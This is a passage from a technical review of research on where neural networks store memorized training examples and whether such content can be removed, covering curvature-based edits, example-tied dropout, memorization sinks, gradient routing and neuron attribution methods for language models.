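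An attention head in layer 1 stood out. Attention heads control which earlier tokens the model draws information from, and this one attended mostly to rare tokens. Its attention had a correlation of −0.97 with how common a token was. Changing a rare token in the prompt could also disrupt recall. In one paragraph, replacing only the word "email", about 20 tokens before the continuation began, shortened the correct continuation by 45 tokens. Stoehr and colleagues suggest that the model may use a paragraph's rare words as a signature for looking it up.

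The finding most favorable to the rival view, that memorized content is localized, comes from an editing experiment. Researchers fine-tuned a language model to forget memorized paragraphs while keeping its continuations of other text. Changing only the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients erased more of the memorized text, and disturbed the other continuations less, than changing all the weights. Changing a random 0.1% failed.

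This is some localization, but it falls well short of finding one paragraph's neurons. A tenth of a percent of this model is still around a hundred thousand weights. Large gradients mark the weights that change the output most efficiently, which may not be the weights that store the text. The comparison text was also unmemorized, so the test doesn't show what happened to other memorized paragraphs. In the table above, sparse fine-tuning is also the method that left 36 tokens recoverable. The attention head picks out rare words for every paragraph, so it is a poor target for deleting a single one.

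The head may not matter for all memorized text. Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025), in *Guess or Recall?*, trained image classifiers to recognize patterns in the attention weights of larger Pythia models. The distinguishing patterns were in the lower layers for passages that the model could mostly guess from the prompt, while for passages it had to recall, they were links between neighboring tokens in the upper layers. Dentan and colleagues therefore accept the result about the head but doubt that it extends to every form of memorization. If a model can guess a passage, there may be little specific to that passage to delete.

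Low layers may do more than handle guessing, because the lower-layer parameters that Eichin and colleagues identified mattered for passages chosen to exclude code and repetitive text. They measured the influence of weights during training, while Dentan and colleagues measured attention patterns in the finished model, so both results can be right.

Eichin and colleagues also found that updates from the rest of the training data tended to undo the memorization of passages that appeared more than five times, which would explain why the model needed the repetitions. For rarer memorized passages, the effect of other updates averaged about zero. They infer that these passages occupy directions in weight space that updates from other data mostly don't change. This would make rare passages easier to separate, but the average was also near zero for unmemorized passages, so it doesn't by itself show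 that a passage is stored separately.

### Sorting weight directions by curvature

*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, October 2025) looked for such directions systematically. It started from the known fact that a small change to the weights in some directions makes the loss on a memorized example rise sharply. The steepness of this rise is called curvature. However, each memorized example has its own directions of high curvature, and these mostly disappear in an average over many examples.

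Suppose one weight direction has a curvature of 1 for each of 1,000 examples, and another has a curvature of 100 for a single memorized example and 0 for the rest. The first direction's average curvature is 1, and the second's is 0.1. Sorting directions by average curvature therefore puts general mechanisms at the top and memorization toward the bottom.

Computing the full curvature of a large model is infeasible, so they used an approximation for each feed-forward weight matrix $W$. It rewrites the matrix as

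$$W=\sum_{i,j}C_{ij}\,u_i v_j^{\top},\qquad C_{ij}=u_i^{\top}Wv_j.$$

The vectors $v_j$ are the main directions among the layer's inputs, and the $u_i$ are the main directions among the gradients at its output. Multiplying the strengths of $u_i$ and $v_j$ gives the approximate average curvature of the component they form. Merullo and colleagues kept the highest-curvature components that together made up 60% of the total curvature and set the coefficients of the rest to zero. Unlike a neuron, each component generally includes a little of every weight in the matrix.

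They edited three of the 32 layers in OLMo-2 7B, an open language model. They compared this edit with BalancedSubnet, which is given a list of passages to forget and learns which individual weights to switch off, and with a simpler edit that drops the directions each matrix amplifies least (its smallest singular values). Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

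| | Unedited | Curvature edit | Singular-value edit | BalancedSubnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training passages recited exactly | 99.9% | 3.4% | 3.0% | 6.0% |
| Historical quotations recited exactly | 99.9% | 16.1% | 17.5% | 60.0% |
| Perplexity | 19.04 | 22.84 | 22.49 | 23.59 |

BalancedSubnet had trained on passages like those in the first row and did much worse on the quotations, which were new to it. The two other edits used no list of passages, although the researchers did use known memorized text to choose which layers to edit. The singular-value edit did about as well as the curvature edit, so the language results don't show that curvature is the best way to sort directions. The curvature edit did better in an image classifier trained with 10% random labels. It cut the share of mislabeled images that kept their wrong labels from 81.6% to 3.5%. The classifier then gave 66.5% of the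 mislabeled images their true labels, compared with 58.9% after the singular-value edit. Its accuracy on new images also rose.

So a model can lose most of its ability to recite memorized text and keep much, but not all, of its general ability. The edited language model performed at 95–106% of its original level on logical reasoning, 93–99% on questions that came with a source text, 74–86% on factual questions without one, and 66–74% on arithmetic. In one word problem it reproduced the original model's reasoning exactly but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Recall of rare facts declined most. Accuracy at naming companies' chief executives fell by 78%, while accuracy at naming countries' largest cities barely changed.

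These losses are the best evidence here for sharing, since the same weight directions were used for recitation, arithmetic and rare facts. The separation was also partial. At one layer, the lower half of the components responded about 23% more strongly to memorized text than to ordinary text, so ordinary text activated them too. Merullo and colleagues call memorization "hard to pinpoint (and likely highly distributed)", though they could narrow the relevant directions to certain early and late layers. They don't claim to have fully removed any memory, and they expect that further training could bring some back. When they shifted the prompts, the average match rose from 6.6 tokens to 13.3.

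The edit does not delete a chosen example, because it removes whatever has low average curvature, and averaging discards the information about which example each direction belonged to. Separating memorized content may also be difficult without knowing in advance which examples to leave out. When Bernstein and colleagues calculated the whole network's average curvature exactly, using only correctly labeled images, the top directions captured the true classes and largely ignored the wrong labels. When they included the mislabeled images, this separation broke down, although it survived in some individual layers.

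### Why training might reuse general features

Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, give a theoretical reason to expect sharing. They consider a network with two layers and no nonlinear function between them, $f(x)=W_{\text{proj}}W_{\text{fc}}\,x$, which is equivalent to a single matrix $W=W_{\text{proj}}W_{\text{fc}}$. The network is trained with squared loss on many examples seen once and one example seen repeatedly. Each input has a general part, which carries meaning, and an identifying part. The identifying part of the repeated example is a vector $n$ of length 1, at right angles to the identifying parts of all the other examples.

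Let $W^*$ be the smallest matrix that fits everything except the repeated example, and let $\Delta$ be the change in output needed to fit that example too. Size here means the square root of the sum of squared entries. The tidy way to memorize the example is

$$W_{\text{dis}}=W^*+\Delta\,n^{\top},\qquad \|W_{\text{dis}}\|^2=\|W^*\|^2+\|\Delta\|^2.$$

Anyone could later delete the example by subtracting the last term, and no other output would change. The alternative is to spread $\Delta$ over the $r$ directions that $W^*$ already uses, plus one new one. If $\sigma_i$ are the strengths of the existing directions, this entangled solution satisfies

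$$\|W_{\text{ent}}\|^2\le\|W^*\|^2+\frac{2\|\Delta\|}{r+1}\sum_{i=1}^{r}\sigma_i+\frac{\|\Delta\|^2}{r+1}.$$

With nine existing directions of strength 0.05 and a $\Delta$ of size 2, the tidy solution adds 4 to the squared size and the entangled one adds at most 0.58. By an earlier theorem, gradient flow, an idealized gradient descent with infinitely small steps, ends at the smallest matrix that fits the data. Gradient flow therefore does not converge to the tidy, or disentangled, solution, which is the informal theorem of Ghosal and colleagues.

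The theorem's assumptions are restrictive. The existing directions must be weak, $\Delta$ must be large and at right angles to the outputs $W^*$ can produce, and training must start with the second layer at zero and the first in a special arrangement. Real language models have nonlinear layers and attention, use a different loss, and rarely fit their data perfectly. The theorem rules out only complete separation, and it doesn't quantify how much of the memorization depends on general features or how much damage a deletion would do.

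A small example illustrates the mechanism. Suppose an item has a shared feature of size 3 and a unique feature of size 1, and the network must raise its output for the item by 1. The smallest change that achieves this adds 0.3 to the shared feature's weight and 0.1 to the unique feature's weight. The shared feature then contributes 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 of the increase and the unique feature 0.1, so resetting the unique weight would remove only a tenth of the effect. If the sizes were swapped, the unique feature would contribute 0.9. This agrees with Ghosal and colleagues' finding that repeated natural stories were harder to remove cleanly than canaries, which are random token sequences inserted in the training data.

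The example leaves out the other items. Raising the shared weight by 0.3 also raises the output by 0.9 for any other item with a shared feature of size 3, and training on that item will counteract this increase. Suppose there is one such item, with its own unique feature of size 1, and its output must stay the same. With the smallest change that meets this condition, about 0.47 of the increase comes from the shared feature, and the other item's unique weight falls by 0.47 to compensate. Resetting the shared weight later would lower the other item's output by 0.47, which is collateral damage. With ten such items, only 0.09 of the increase comes from the shared feature.

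The tendency to reuse a feature thus weakens as more items constrain it. Ghosal and colleagues assume that an entangled solution fitting all the data exists, but do not construct one. How far their argument applies to a real model depends on how tightly the rest of its training data constrains the features that an item shares.

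## The view that separation must be built in during training

Ordinary training may never separate a memorized example from everything else, but researchers can design the training to do so. They choose in advance which neurons will hold the information specific to each example, then train the network so that this information collects there. Nobody has to search for those neurons later. The drawback is that researchers must choose the neurons before training, when nobody knows which examples will need deleting, so the method can't help with models that already exist.

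### Example-tied dropout

Maini and colleagues designed a method of this kind, example-tied dropout, after their search suggested that wrong labels depend on few neurons.

1. In each layer, set aside a fraction $p_{\text{gen}}$ of the neurons to be active for every image. These are the generalization neurons.
2. Treat the rest as memorization neurons. Before training, assign each training image a random subset of them, whose size depends on a second fraction, $p_{\text{mem}}$.
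3. Whenever an image comes up in training, run the network with the generalization neurons and that image's own memorization neurons, and set the other memorization neurons to zero. Update the weights as usual.
4. After training, ablate all the memorization neurons.

Ordinary dropout switches off a new random set of neurons at every step, whereas this method switches off the same set each time it trains on a given image. The same memorization neurons are therefore on whenever the network trains on a mislabeled image of a cat, and they are off for most other images. The network can use them to fit the wrong label with little effect on its answers for other cats. Features common to many images can develop in the neurons that all images share.

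Maini and colleagues tested the method with a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, MNIST and SVHN (photographed house numbers), with 10% of the labels wrong. The table gives accuracy before and after they ablated the memorization neurons. For mislabeled images, accuracy means agreement with the wrong label.

| Dataset | Clean training images | Mislabeled training images | New images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% → 99.2% | 100% → 0.1% | 99.0% → 99.3% |
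| SVHN | 99.9% → 95.8% | 99.6% → 1.4% | 89.5% → 89.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 99.9% → 90.8% | 99.3% → 3.1% | 79.3% → 82.7% |

The figures for mislabeled images understate how much the ablation removed, because a network that never trained on a wrong label would still sometimes output it by mistake. On CIFAR-10, the ablated network misclassifies 17.3% of new images. The wrong labels were random choices among nine incorrect classes, so about a ninth of its mistakes, or 1.9% of its answers, should match them by chance. The same calculation gives 1.2% for SVHN and 0.08% for MNIST. The measured values are only slightly higher, so the ablation removed almost everything the networks had memorized about the wrong labels.

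A network with few active neurons might have had no room to memorize, so Maini and colleagues also trained two networks of comparable sparsity on CIFAR-10. One used standard dropout and the other lacked most of its connections. Both fitted more than 99% of the wrong labels, so limiting the number of active neurons was not enough to prevent memorization.

They also tried twelve settings on CIFAR-10, with $p_{\text{gen}}$ from 0.1 to 0.6 and $p_{\text{mem}}$ at 0.1 or 0.2. With both at 0.1, the ablated network got 84.2% of the clean images right and kept 2.9% of the wrong labels. With $p_{\text{gen}}$ at 0.6 and $p_{\text{mem}}$ at 0.2, it got 95.0% right and kept 6.9%. More generalization neurons preserved more of the clean images but also kept more of the wrong labels. The paper lists its main result, 90.8% and 3.1%, under $p_{\text{gen}}=0.3$ in the grid of settings but under 0.4 in the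 comparison with the sparse networks. The grid has 91.7% and 3.4% at 0.4, so the discrepancy hardly matters.

The effect on clean images matters more. Of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, 5,000 had wrong labels. The ablation made the network forget roughly 4,800 of those, but also roughly 4,100 of the 45,000 clean images, so nearly half of the forgotten images had correct labels.

Maini and colleagues reply that most of these clean images were ambiguous, exceptional or wrongly labeled in the original dataset, so the network had to memorize them too. They show examples, which do look odd, but don't say how many there are. In their layer tests, they count about 1,000 atypical images in CIFAR-10 and 5,000 in MNIST. If that is right, atypical images could make up at most a quarter of the 4,100. But the two figures may be swapped, since MNIST is a much easier dataset. CIFAR-10 would then have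 about 5,000 atypical images, more than enough to account for all 4,100.

Even if the reply is right, the ablation isn't specific, so somebody who wanted to delete one mislabeled photograph would also lose thousands of correctly labeled ones. By Feldman's argument, some of these would have been useful as the only examples of their kind, although accuracy on new CIFAR-10 images rose in this case.

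The ablation also left much memorization behind. The ablated network gets 90.8% of clean training images right but only 82.7% of new ones. If it retained nothing specific to the training images, the two figures should be about equal. The gap of 8 percentage points corresponds to roughly 3,600 clean images that it still gets right because it trained on them, down from about 7,700 before the ablation. The method removed nearly all the memorization of wrong labels but, on this rough estimate, only about half that of clean images.

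### A later test

In *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025) tested example-tied dropout on other kinds of bad data. Mozer also co-wrote the original paper. The team corrupted 1,000 training images by giving them random wrong labels, swapping labels between two classes, or adding the same visual trigger to all of them and labeling them all as one class.

Example-tied dropout dealt well with random labels but failed on the trigger. The network learns a pattern that appears in many images with the same label as it would any other feature, in the neurons that all images share. The method thus separates rare content from common content, which only sometimes matches the division between what someone wants to delete and what they want to keep. This is a problem for repeated text because, if every copy of a passage had its own memorization neurons, the content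 the copies share could end up in the generalization neurons.

Schoepf and colleagues also found that a ResNet-9 was less accurate after ablation than a network of the same size that they trained in the ordinary way. With half of its capacity left, the ablated network classified 88.0% of new CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 89.9% for the ordinary network. They attribute the difference to optimizing the network with memorization neurons during training, then using it without them. This is compatible with the rise from 79.3% to 82.7% in the original experiment, which compared one network before and after ablation and didn't measure what ordinary training would have achieved.

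Their own method, REM, casts some doubt on whether the separation must be built in from the start. It adds new neurons to a network that has already had ordinary training, then trains the original part to stop giving the known corrupted images their bad labels. Next, it continues training on the whole dataset, with all the known corrupted images assigned to the same new neurons, and finally it discards those neurons. On average over the three kinds of corruption, and with between 10% and 100% of the corrupted images known, the resulting network gave 81% of the corrupted images their true labels, compared with 57% for example-tied dropout alone and 35% for ordinary training. Accuracy on new images was 90.5%. However, REM still needs a second round of training on the full dataset, and it removes a group of images together.

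### Whether each example has neurons of its own

On their project page, Maini and colleagues describe memorization neurons as firing only for the corresponding training example. That isn't possible in a network of this size. A layer with 512 channels and $p_{\text{gen}}=0.3$ has about 154 channels that are active for every image, which leaves 358 for memorization. With 50,000 training images, each of those 358 channels would have to serve about 140 images on average, even if each image used only one.

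In practice, images get many more channels than that. Schoepf and colleagues let each image use 20% of the memorization neurons, which would be about 72 channels in this layer. About 10,000 images then use each channel, and two randomly chosen images share about 14 channels.

Hardly any two images would have exactly the same 72 channels, so the combination could still identify an image. But ablating one image's channels would also remove about a fifth of every other image's, which might do little harm or might erase many other wrong labels. Neither Maini and colleagues nor Schoepf and colleagues report ablating one image's channels alone. They always ablate all the memorization neurons together.

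A network in use receives new images, which have no assigned neurons, so the natural choice is to leave all the memorization neurons off. Deleting one example while keeping the others would require leaving the other memorization neurons on. However, the network never ran with all of those on during training, so it's unclear how well it would work that way.

### Gradient masking and co-adaptation

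Another approach is to restrict which weights an example can change, while leaving every neuron active. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, do this by masking gradients. Suppose a layer produces activations $z$, and the mask $m$ has a 1 for each neuron that the current example may train and a 0 for each of the others. The layer passes on

$$\tilde z=m\odot z+(1-m)\odot\mathrm{stop}(z),$$

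where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The operation $\mathrm{stop}$ leaves the value of $z$ unchanged but makes the training algorithm treat it as a constant. The output $\tilde z$ therefore equals $z$, and the network's answer is the same as without the mask. But corrections flow back only through the neurons marked 1.

Cloud and colleagues used this to remove topics. In a small model trained on simple children's stories, they routed words from stories that mention forests, trees or woodlands to a set of extra neurons. They deleted those neurons after training, then briefly fine-tuned the model to repair the damage. In a model with 700 million parameters, they routed 20 words and word fragments related to virology, such as "virus" and "RNA", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers.

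Ablating the chosen neurons in the larger model raised its loss by 1.69 on virology texts and by 1.94 on ordinary text, so the immediate damage was greater on the text that was not supposed to be affected. To repair the model, the researchers fine-tuned it on ordinary text for 32 steps. They then retrained it on two virology texts to test whether the knowledge would come back easily. After this, the loss was 0.18 above its original level on virology and 0.03 above it on ordinary text, so the lasting effect was fairly specific to virology.

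Ghosal and colleagues adapted gradient masking to repeated passages. They trained a 344-million-parameter model on about 20,000 children's stories from the TinyStories collection, plus 100 others repeated 128 times each. In the feed-forward layers, the repeated stories could change only one set of neurons, called memorization neurons, while all other stories could change only a second set, called generalization neurons. The separation failed in two ways, although it seems complete in principle.

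First, the model did worse on new stories than an ordinarily trained one, even with no neurons removed. Repeated stories contain ordinary grammar and vocabulary as well as their own wording, but the generalization neurons learned nothing from them.

Second, removing the memorization neurons made the model even worse on new stories, and the damage grew as training went on. Ghosal and colleagues call the cause co-adaptation. Suppose the right score for some word in an ordinary story is 1, and a memorization neuron, trained only on a repeated story, adds 0.3 to it. Masking affects only the gradients, so the neuron is also active on the ordinary story, and the generalization neurons learn to supply the remaining 0.7. The model's answer for the ordinary story now depends on the memorization neuron, so ablating that neuron reduces the score to 0.7.

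They also prove a version of this for a simplified network with two linear layers, of which only the second is trainable. Let $f_d$ be the network after ablation and $\hat f$ a network that never trained on the memorized example. Then

$$\|f_d(x)-\hat f(x)\|\ \ge\ N\gamma(1-\gamma)^N c^2\,\|x\|,$$

where $N$ is the number of training steps since the memorized example last came up, $\gamma$ is the learning rate, and $c>0$ is the smallest similarity between any two examples. Ghosal and colleagues take this to predict that co-adaptation increases with further training. But the right-hand side grows only for about $1/\gamma$ steps and then shrinks toward zero. With a learning rate of 0.01, it peaks after about 100 steps. The theorem shows that co-adaptation can happen even with perfectly separated gradients, but the evidence that it keeps growing comes from the experiment.

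In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) changed the procedure in a way that should prevent co-adaptation. Text on the unwanted topic still updates only the weights reserved for that topic. The procedure now also sets those weights to zero while the model processes text that is clearly on other topics, so the rest of the model has to learn to work without them. Text whose topic is uncertain trains the whole model as usual.

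They trained a model of 254 million parameters on the English Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology. At any given level of performance on other topics, it was worse at biology than models trained on data with the biology articles filtered out. It needed about 6% more computation to match an ordinarily trained model on general knowledge. Bringing it back to the normal level on biology took 92 million tokens of biology text, as many as for a model trained on strictly filtered data, while a model edited after ordinary training needed only 13 million.

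This is good evidence that separation during training can remove a topic thoroughly, at least in a small model. It's less relevant to removing a single passage, because all of biology uses the same reserved weights, and deleting them can't remove one article and leave the rest. The other weights also learn nothing from text labeled as biology. That is the aim when a whole topic is unwanted, but it was the first problem Ghosal and colleagues found with repeated stories.

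### Memorization sinks

Ghosal and colleagues adapted example-tied dropout to text. They call their memorization neurons sinks and the method MemSinks.

1. Divide the hidden neurons in each feed-forward part into shared neurons and a pool of sinks. In the main TinyStories experiment, 70% were shared.
2. Give every training sequence an identifier. In the larger experiments, this was a hash, a number computed from the tokens of the document, so that identical copies get the same identifier.
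3. Use the identifier to select a fraction $p$ of the sinks, 30% in the main experiment. The selection looks random but is the same every time the sequence appears.
4. Train on the sequence with the shared neurons and the selected sinks active, and update both.
5. After training, remove all the sinks.

The identifiers solve the problem of repeated text, because every copy of a passage uses the same sinks. The shared neurons can learn general language from repeated passages, which they couldn't do under gradient masking. Because each sink is off for most sequences, the shared neurons can't learn to rely on it, which should limit co-adaptation.

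The shared neurons can memorize a passage when it appears in training, and the method depends on their forgetting it afterward. Training on other text reinforces what that text has in common with the passage but tends to overwrite what is specific to the passage, in whichever neurons are active. The shared neurons are always active, so they undergo all of this overwriting, while the passage's sink neurons are off for most of it.

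Suppose each appearance of a passage raises the score of its next word by 1 through the shared neurons and by 1 through its sinks. Between appearances, the model trains on 80 other sequences, each of which lowers the score by 0.01 through each of these two groups that it activates. All 80 activate the shared neurons, which lose 0.8 of each gain and keep 0.2. Only 30% activate the sinks, which lose 0.24 and keep 0.76. After ten appearances, the shared neurons contribute 2 and the sinks 7.6. The difference should be larger in real training, because once the sinks fit the passage well, the loss on it is small and new appearances hardly change the shared neurons, while other sequences continue to reduce their contribution.

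Ghosal and colleagues prove bounds of this form for a simplified model. If $k$ of the $N$ training steps are on the passage, the scores for the memorized word satisfy

$$s_{\text{shared}}\le\gamma k(1-c_{\min})-\gamma(N-k)\,\epsilon\,c_{\min},$$
$$s_{\text{sinks}}\ge\gamma k(1-c_{\max})-\gamma(N-k)\,p\,\epsilon\,c_{\max}.$$

Here $c_{\min}$ and $c_{\max}$ are limits on the probability that the model gives the word, and $\epsilon$ measures how similar the passage's activations are to those of other sequences. The first term in each line is what the passage adds, and the second is what other sequences take away. For the sinks, the second term is smaller by the factor $p$. The proof has a gap because it defines $\epsilon$ as the smallest similarity to any other sequence, but a guarantee about how much the sinks retain needs the largest. The reasoning still works with that correction, though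 the guaranteed advantage of the sinks is smaller.

The experiments give some direct support for the mechanism. When a single story appeared every 40 steps, the loss on it fluctuated much less with sinks than in ordinary training, so the sinks were protecting what the model had learned about it. With the sinks removed, the loss on repeated stories fell at first and then began to rise late in training, because the shared neurons had memorized some of the wording early on and later forgot it.

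It's less clear that shared neurons would forget passages that appear only a few times, as private information often does. In Pythia, other training data had little effect on such passages on average. If that also holds with sinks, the shared neurons may keep their part of a rare memorized passage. Eichin and colleagues also found that forgetting in the lower layers became weaker in larger models. Both findings concern ordinary training without sinks, so they are a reason for doubt but don't show that shared neurons would retain these passages.

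### How well the sinks work

In the TinyStories experiment, removing the sinks left a model that did about as well on new stories as an ordinarily trained one. The ordinary model's loss on the repeated stories was close to zero. With the sinks removed, the loss on those stories rose to about 66% of the loss of a model that had not memorized them, so by this measure the method removed roughly two thirds of the memorization.

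Ghosal and colleagues then trained models with 360 million parameters on 1 billion tokens and models with 1.7 billion parameters on 2 billion tokens. Most of the text came from SlimPajama, a large general collection, with 5,000 TinyStories documents mixed in and repeated. After ordinary training, the loss on the repeated stories was about 200 times lower than on new ones. Removing the sinks closed at least half of this gap, and more in a setting with 20 repetitions, while the loss on new stories was about the same as with ordinary training.

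Closing half the gap leaves a lot of information about the memorized text in the model. Suppose the loss per token is 2 on new stories and 0.01 on memorized ones, and removing the sinks raises the loss on memorized stories to 1. The typical probability of the right next token in a memorized story falls from 99% to 37%, compared with 14% for a new story. The model probably wouldn't recite a long passage, but over 50 tokens it would still give the memorized text more than $10^{21}$ times the probability of comparable new text. Anyone who had the passage could therefore tell that it was in the training data. Ghosal and colleagues measure only loss and leave deliberate attempts at extraction to future work.

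An alternative is to remove the duplicates before training. Ghosal and colleagues found that their method did as well as or better than de-duplication on new stories, because seeing the stories repeatedly helped the model learn a kind of text that was otherwise rare in its training data. Where repetition doesn't help, de-duplication is simpler, and it needs no more information than the sinks, since both require knowing which documents are copies of each other.

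That information is often imperfect. In a test on TinyStories, Ghosal and colleagues gave repeated stories a wrong identifier some of the time. The method still worked when up to 10% of appearances had a wrong identifier, but was much less effective at 50%. Real copies may be harder to handle because a hash changes completely if one word changes. A news article that appears on many websites, each with its own header, would get different sinks on each site. The model would then learn the article as common content, which example-tied dropout failed to remove. An identifier based on approximate matching might help.

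Activating 30% of the sinks for each sequence worked best, while activating 70% exposed them to too much interference. Smaller models lost more general ability than larger ones, which is encouraging for scaling up. Still, 1.7 billion parameters is small by current standards, and 2 billion tokens is little more than one per parameter. Shilov and colleagues used about 19 per parameter for one of their small models. Their method is the closest successor in spirit, but it has the same limitation of scale and doesn't target individual passages. LACUNA, a testbed for localization methods, uses masked training for a different purpose.

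Success on new stories doesn't show that the model kept everything worth keeping. The edit by Merullo and colleagues did the most damage to recall of rare facts, and simple children's stories contain few of those. Removing every sink could do similar damage in a model trained on an encyclopedia.

As with example-tied dropout, the sinks of different sequences overlap. The TinyStories model had about 1,230 sinks in each layer and selected about 370 of them for each sequence, so two sequences had about 110 in common. Ghosal and colleagues remove all the sinks in every evaluation and do not report removing only those of a single passage. Their experiments therefore show that a model can keep much of its memorization in a known place, but do not show that one memorized passage can be deleted from there while the others remain intact.

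Complete separation is possible if the parts of the system share nothing. Cloud and colleagues compare their approach to SISA, an older method that trains several independent models on different subsets of the data and combines their answers. Dropping one model removes the chosen item and everything else that came from its subset. To keep the other items' contribution, someone must retrain the model without the chosen item.

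## How neurons are chosen in a trained language model

The language models already in use have no sinks or other reserved neurons, so anyone deleting a passage by ablation must first work out which neurons to ablate. Maini and colleagues could remove channels one at a time until the model's label for an image changed, but a passage has no single label, and a language model can have hundreds of thousands of neurons. Chang and colleagues compared five methods that give every feed-forward neuron an attribution score, an estimate of its importance for recalling one target passage. They then ablated the neurons with the highest scores.

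They split each passage $x$ into a prefix $p$, which serves as the prompt, and a suffix $s$ of $T$ tokens, which the model should recall. For the Pythia models the prefix had 32 tokens and the suffix 48. Three of the methods use what Chang and colleagues call the memorization loss,

$$\ell(x)=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(s_t\mid p,s_{<t}),$$

where $P$ is the probability that the model gives to the right token $s_t$ after the prefix and the earlier suffix tokens $s_{<t}$. If the model gives every right token a probability of 0.99, the loss is 0.01, and if it gives each of them 0.5, the loss is 0.69. The model always receives the correct earlier tokens, so a mistake on one token doesn't carry over to the next.

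Each method selects the top $k$% of neurons in every layer, with $k$ set to 0.1 or 0.5 in the deletion tests. Pythia-6.9B has 32 layers of 16,384 neurons, so 0.5% is 82 neurons per layer. Chang and colleagues exclude the lowest layer because ablating neurons there damages the model's recall of every passage, so at 0.5% they ablate about 2,500 neurons in total. They use a quota for each layer because all five methods give higher scores to neurons in the bottom layers, and a single ranking of the whole network would select hardly any from the upper layers. However, the quota takes neurons from each layer whether or not recall of the passage depends on that layer. The experimenter also sets $k$, so the number of selected neurons is not an estimate of how many the model uses to recall the passage.

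### Scoring neurons one at a time

The most direct method, Zero-Out, ablates each neuron alone and records how much the memorization loss rises:

$$A(i)=\ell_{\setminus i}(x)-\ell(x),$$

where $\ell_{\setminus i}$ is the loss without neuron $i$. A high score means that recall suffers when this neuron is missing and all the others are working. The method is very slow, since Pythia-6.9B has more than half a million neurons to test. Scoring them for one passage took about 8.5 hours on a single graphics processor, and 500 passages would have taken almost six months, so Chang and colleagues did not run Zero-Out on that model.

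Activations is the cheapest method, at about 0.3 seconds per passage. Each neuron adds a term $h_iv_i$ to its layer's output, and the score is the average size of that term over the suffix:

$$A(i)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}|h_{i,t}|\,\|v_i\|.$$

This score measures how much the neuron contributes, but not whether the contribution helps. A neuron that responds strongly to any English text scores high, and so does one that pushes the model away from the right token.

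Gradients do take account of the right token, but a gradient measures only the effect of a tiny change. When a model is nearly certain of the next token, tiny changes make almost no difference, so even important neurons can have gradients near zero. Integrated Gradients (IG) gets around this by silencing the neuron's whole layer, turning it up gradually, and adding up the gradients on the way:

$$A(i)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}h_{i,t}\int_0^1\frac{\partial P_t}{\partial h_i}(\alpha h_t)\,d\alpha.$$

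Here $h_t$ is the list of activations in the layer, $P_t(\alpha h_t)$ is the probability of the correct token when all of them are multiplied by $\alpha$, and $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 1. The scores in a layer add up to the difference between the average probability with the layer's activations unchanged and with them set to zero, so each score is one neuron's share of the layer's contribution. Other researchers had already used IG to look for neurons that store facts or private data. Chang and colleagues approximated the integral with 20 steps, which took about 43 minutes per passage. Using up to 300 steps did not improve the results.

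### Learning which neurons to keep

Chang and colleagues adapted the other two methods from network pruning, which makes a network smaller by removing parts it can do without. Slimming multiplies each neuron's activation by a mask value $m_i$ between 0 and 1. All the mask values start at 1, and the method trains them while the model's weights stay fixed:

$$\min_m\ \ \ell(x;m)+\lambda\sum_i m_i.$$

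The mask is trained to minimize the sum of the memorization loss, computed with the mask in place, and an L1 penalty, weighted by $\lambda$, that discourages keeping neurons on. Each neuron's score is its final mask value. A high score means that the network still uses the neuron to recall the passage when other neurons are switched off. Training the mask takes about 12 seconds.

Slimming leaves most mask values between 0 and 1, but ablation leaves a neuron either fully on or fully off. Suppose ten neurons each add 1 to the score of the right token, and the model needs a total of 3 to recall it. Setting all ten masks to 0.3 gives a total of 3 and a penalty of $3\lambda$. Keeping three neurons fully on and switching off the other seven gives the same total and the same penalty. The penalty therefore doesn't favor the three-neuron solution, and if all ten masks end at 0.3, their values can't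 be used to choose which neurons to ablate.

Hard Concrete solves this by drawing each mask value at random from a distribution that strongly favors exact zeros and ones:

$$\hat m_i=\sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\log\frac{u_i}{1-u_i}+\log m_i\Big)\right),\qquad \bar m_i=\min\big(1,\max(0,\ 1.2\,\hat m_i-0.1)\big).$$

The mask is now $\bar m_i$, and $m_i$ is a positive number that training adjusts. The random number $u_i$ lies between 0 and 1, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how sharply the values separate. With $\beta=0.2$ and $m_i=1$, a draw of $u_i=0.7$ gives $\hat m_i=0.99$, which the second formula stretches to 1.08 and then cuts back to 1. A draw of 0.3 gives a mask of exactly 0. About three quarters of all draws at these settings give a mask of exactly 0 or 1, and changing $m_i$ makes one of these outcomes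 more likely than the other. Unlike a plain coin flip, the formula provides gradients, so ordinary training can adjust $m_i$.

The penalty changes too. It becomes

$$\lambda\sum_i\sigma\!\left(\log m_i-\beta\log\frac{0.1}{1.1}\right),$$

in which each term is the probability that the neuron's mask is above zero. The sum is therefore the expected number of neurons left on. In the example above, ten neurons that are all partly on now cost $10\lambda$, and three that are fully on cost $3\lambda$, so training favors the three. The score is $\sigma(\log m_i)$, and computing it for all neurons takes about a minute.

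Slimming and Hard Concrete erased passages more thoroughly than the other three methods, and Chang and colleagues think this is because learning a mask tests many neurons together. Zero-Out directly measures the effect of removing each neuron, but it was not the best method at either erasing the target passage or sparing others, so the effects of removing single neurons are a poor guide to the effect of removing hundreds. However, both mask methods are sensitive to settings such as $\lambda$ and the learning rate, which Chang and colleagues tuned on five passages per model.

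All five formulas use only the target passage, whereas the search by Maini and colleagues also subtracted the average loss on other examples. Without such a term, a neuron that the model needs for ordinary grammar can score highly for any passage. The scores therefore do not separate neurons that matter only to the target from those that matter to other text as well.

### Two neurons that can replace each other

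Even for the target alone, an important neuron can be hard to find if another one does the same job. Suppose neurons A and B both have an activation of 1 and an output vector of length 1, and that the strength of recall is

$$r=\min(1,\,a+b),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are their activations. Together they supply 2, but recall needs only 1, so either neuron is enough. The table shows how the methods score them, with $r$ in place of the loss or probability.

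| Method | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-Out | 0 | 0 |
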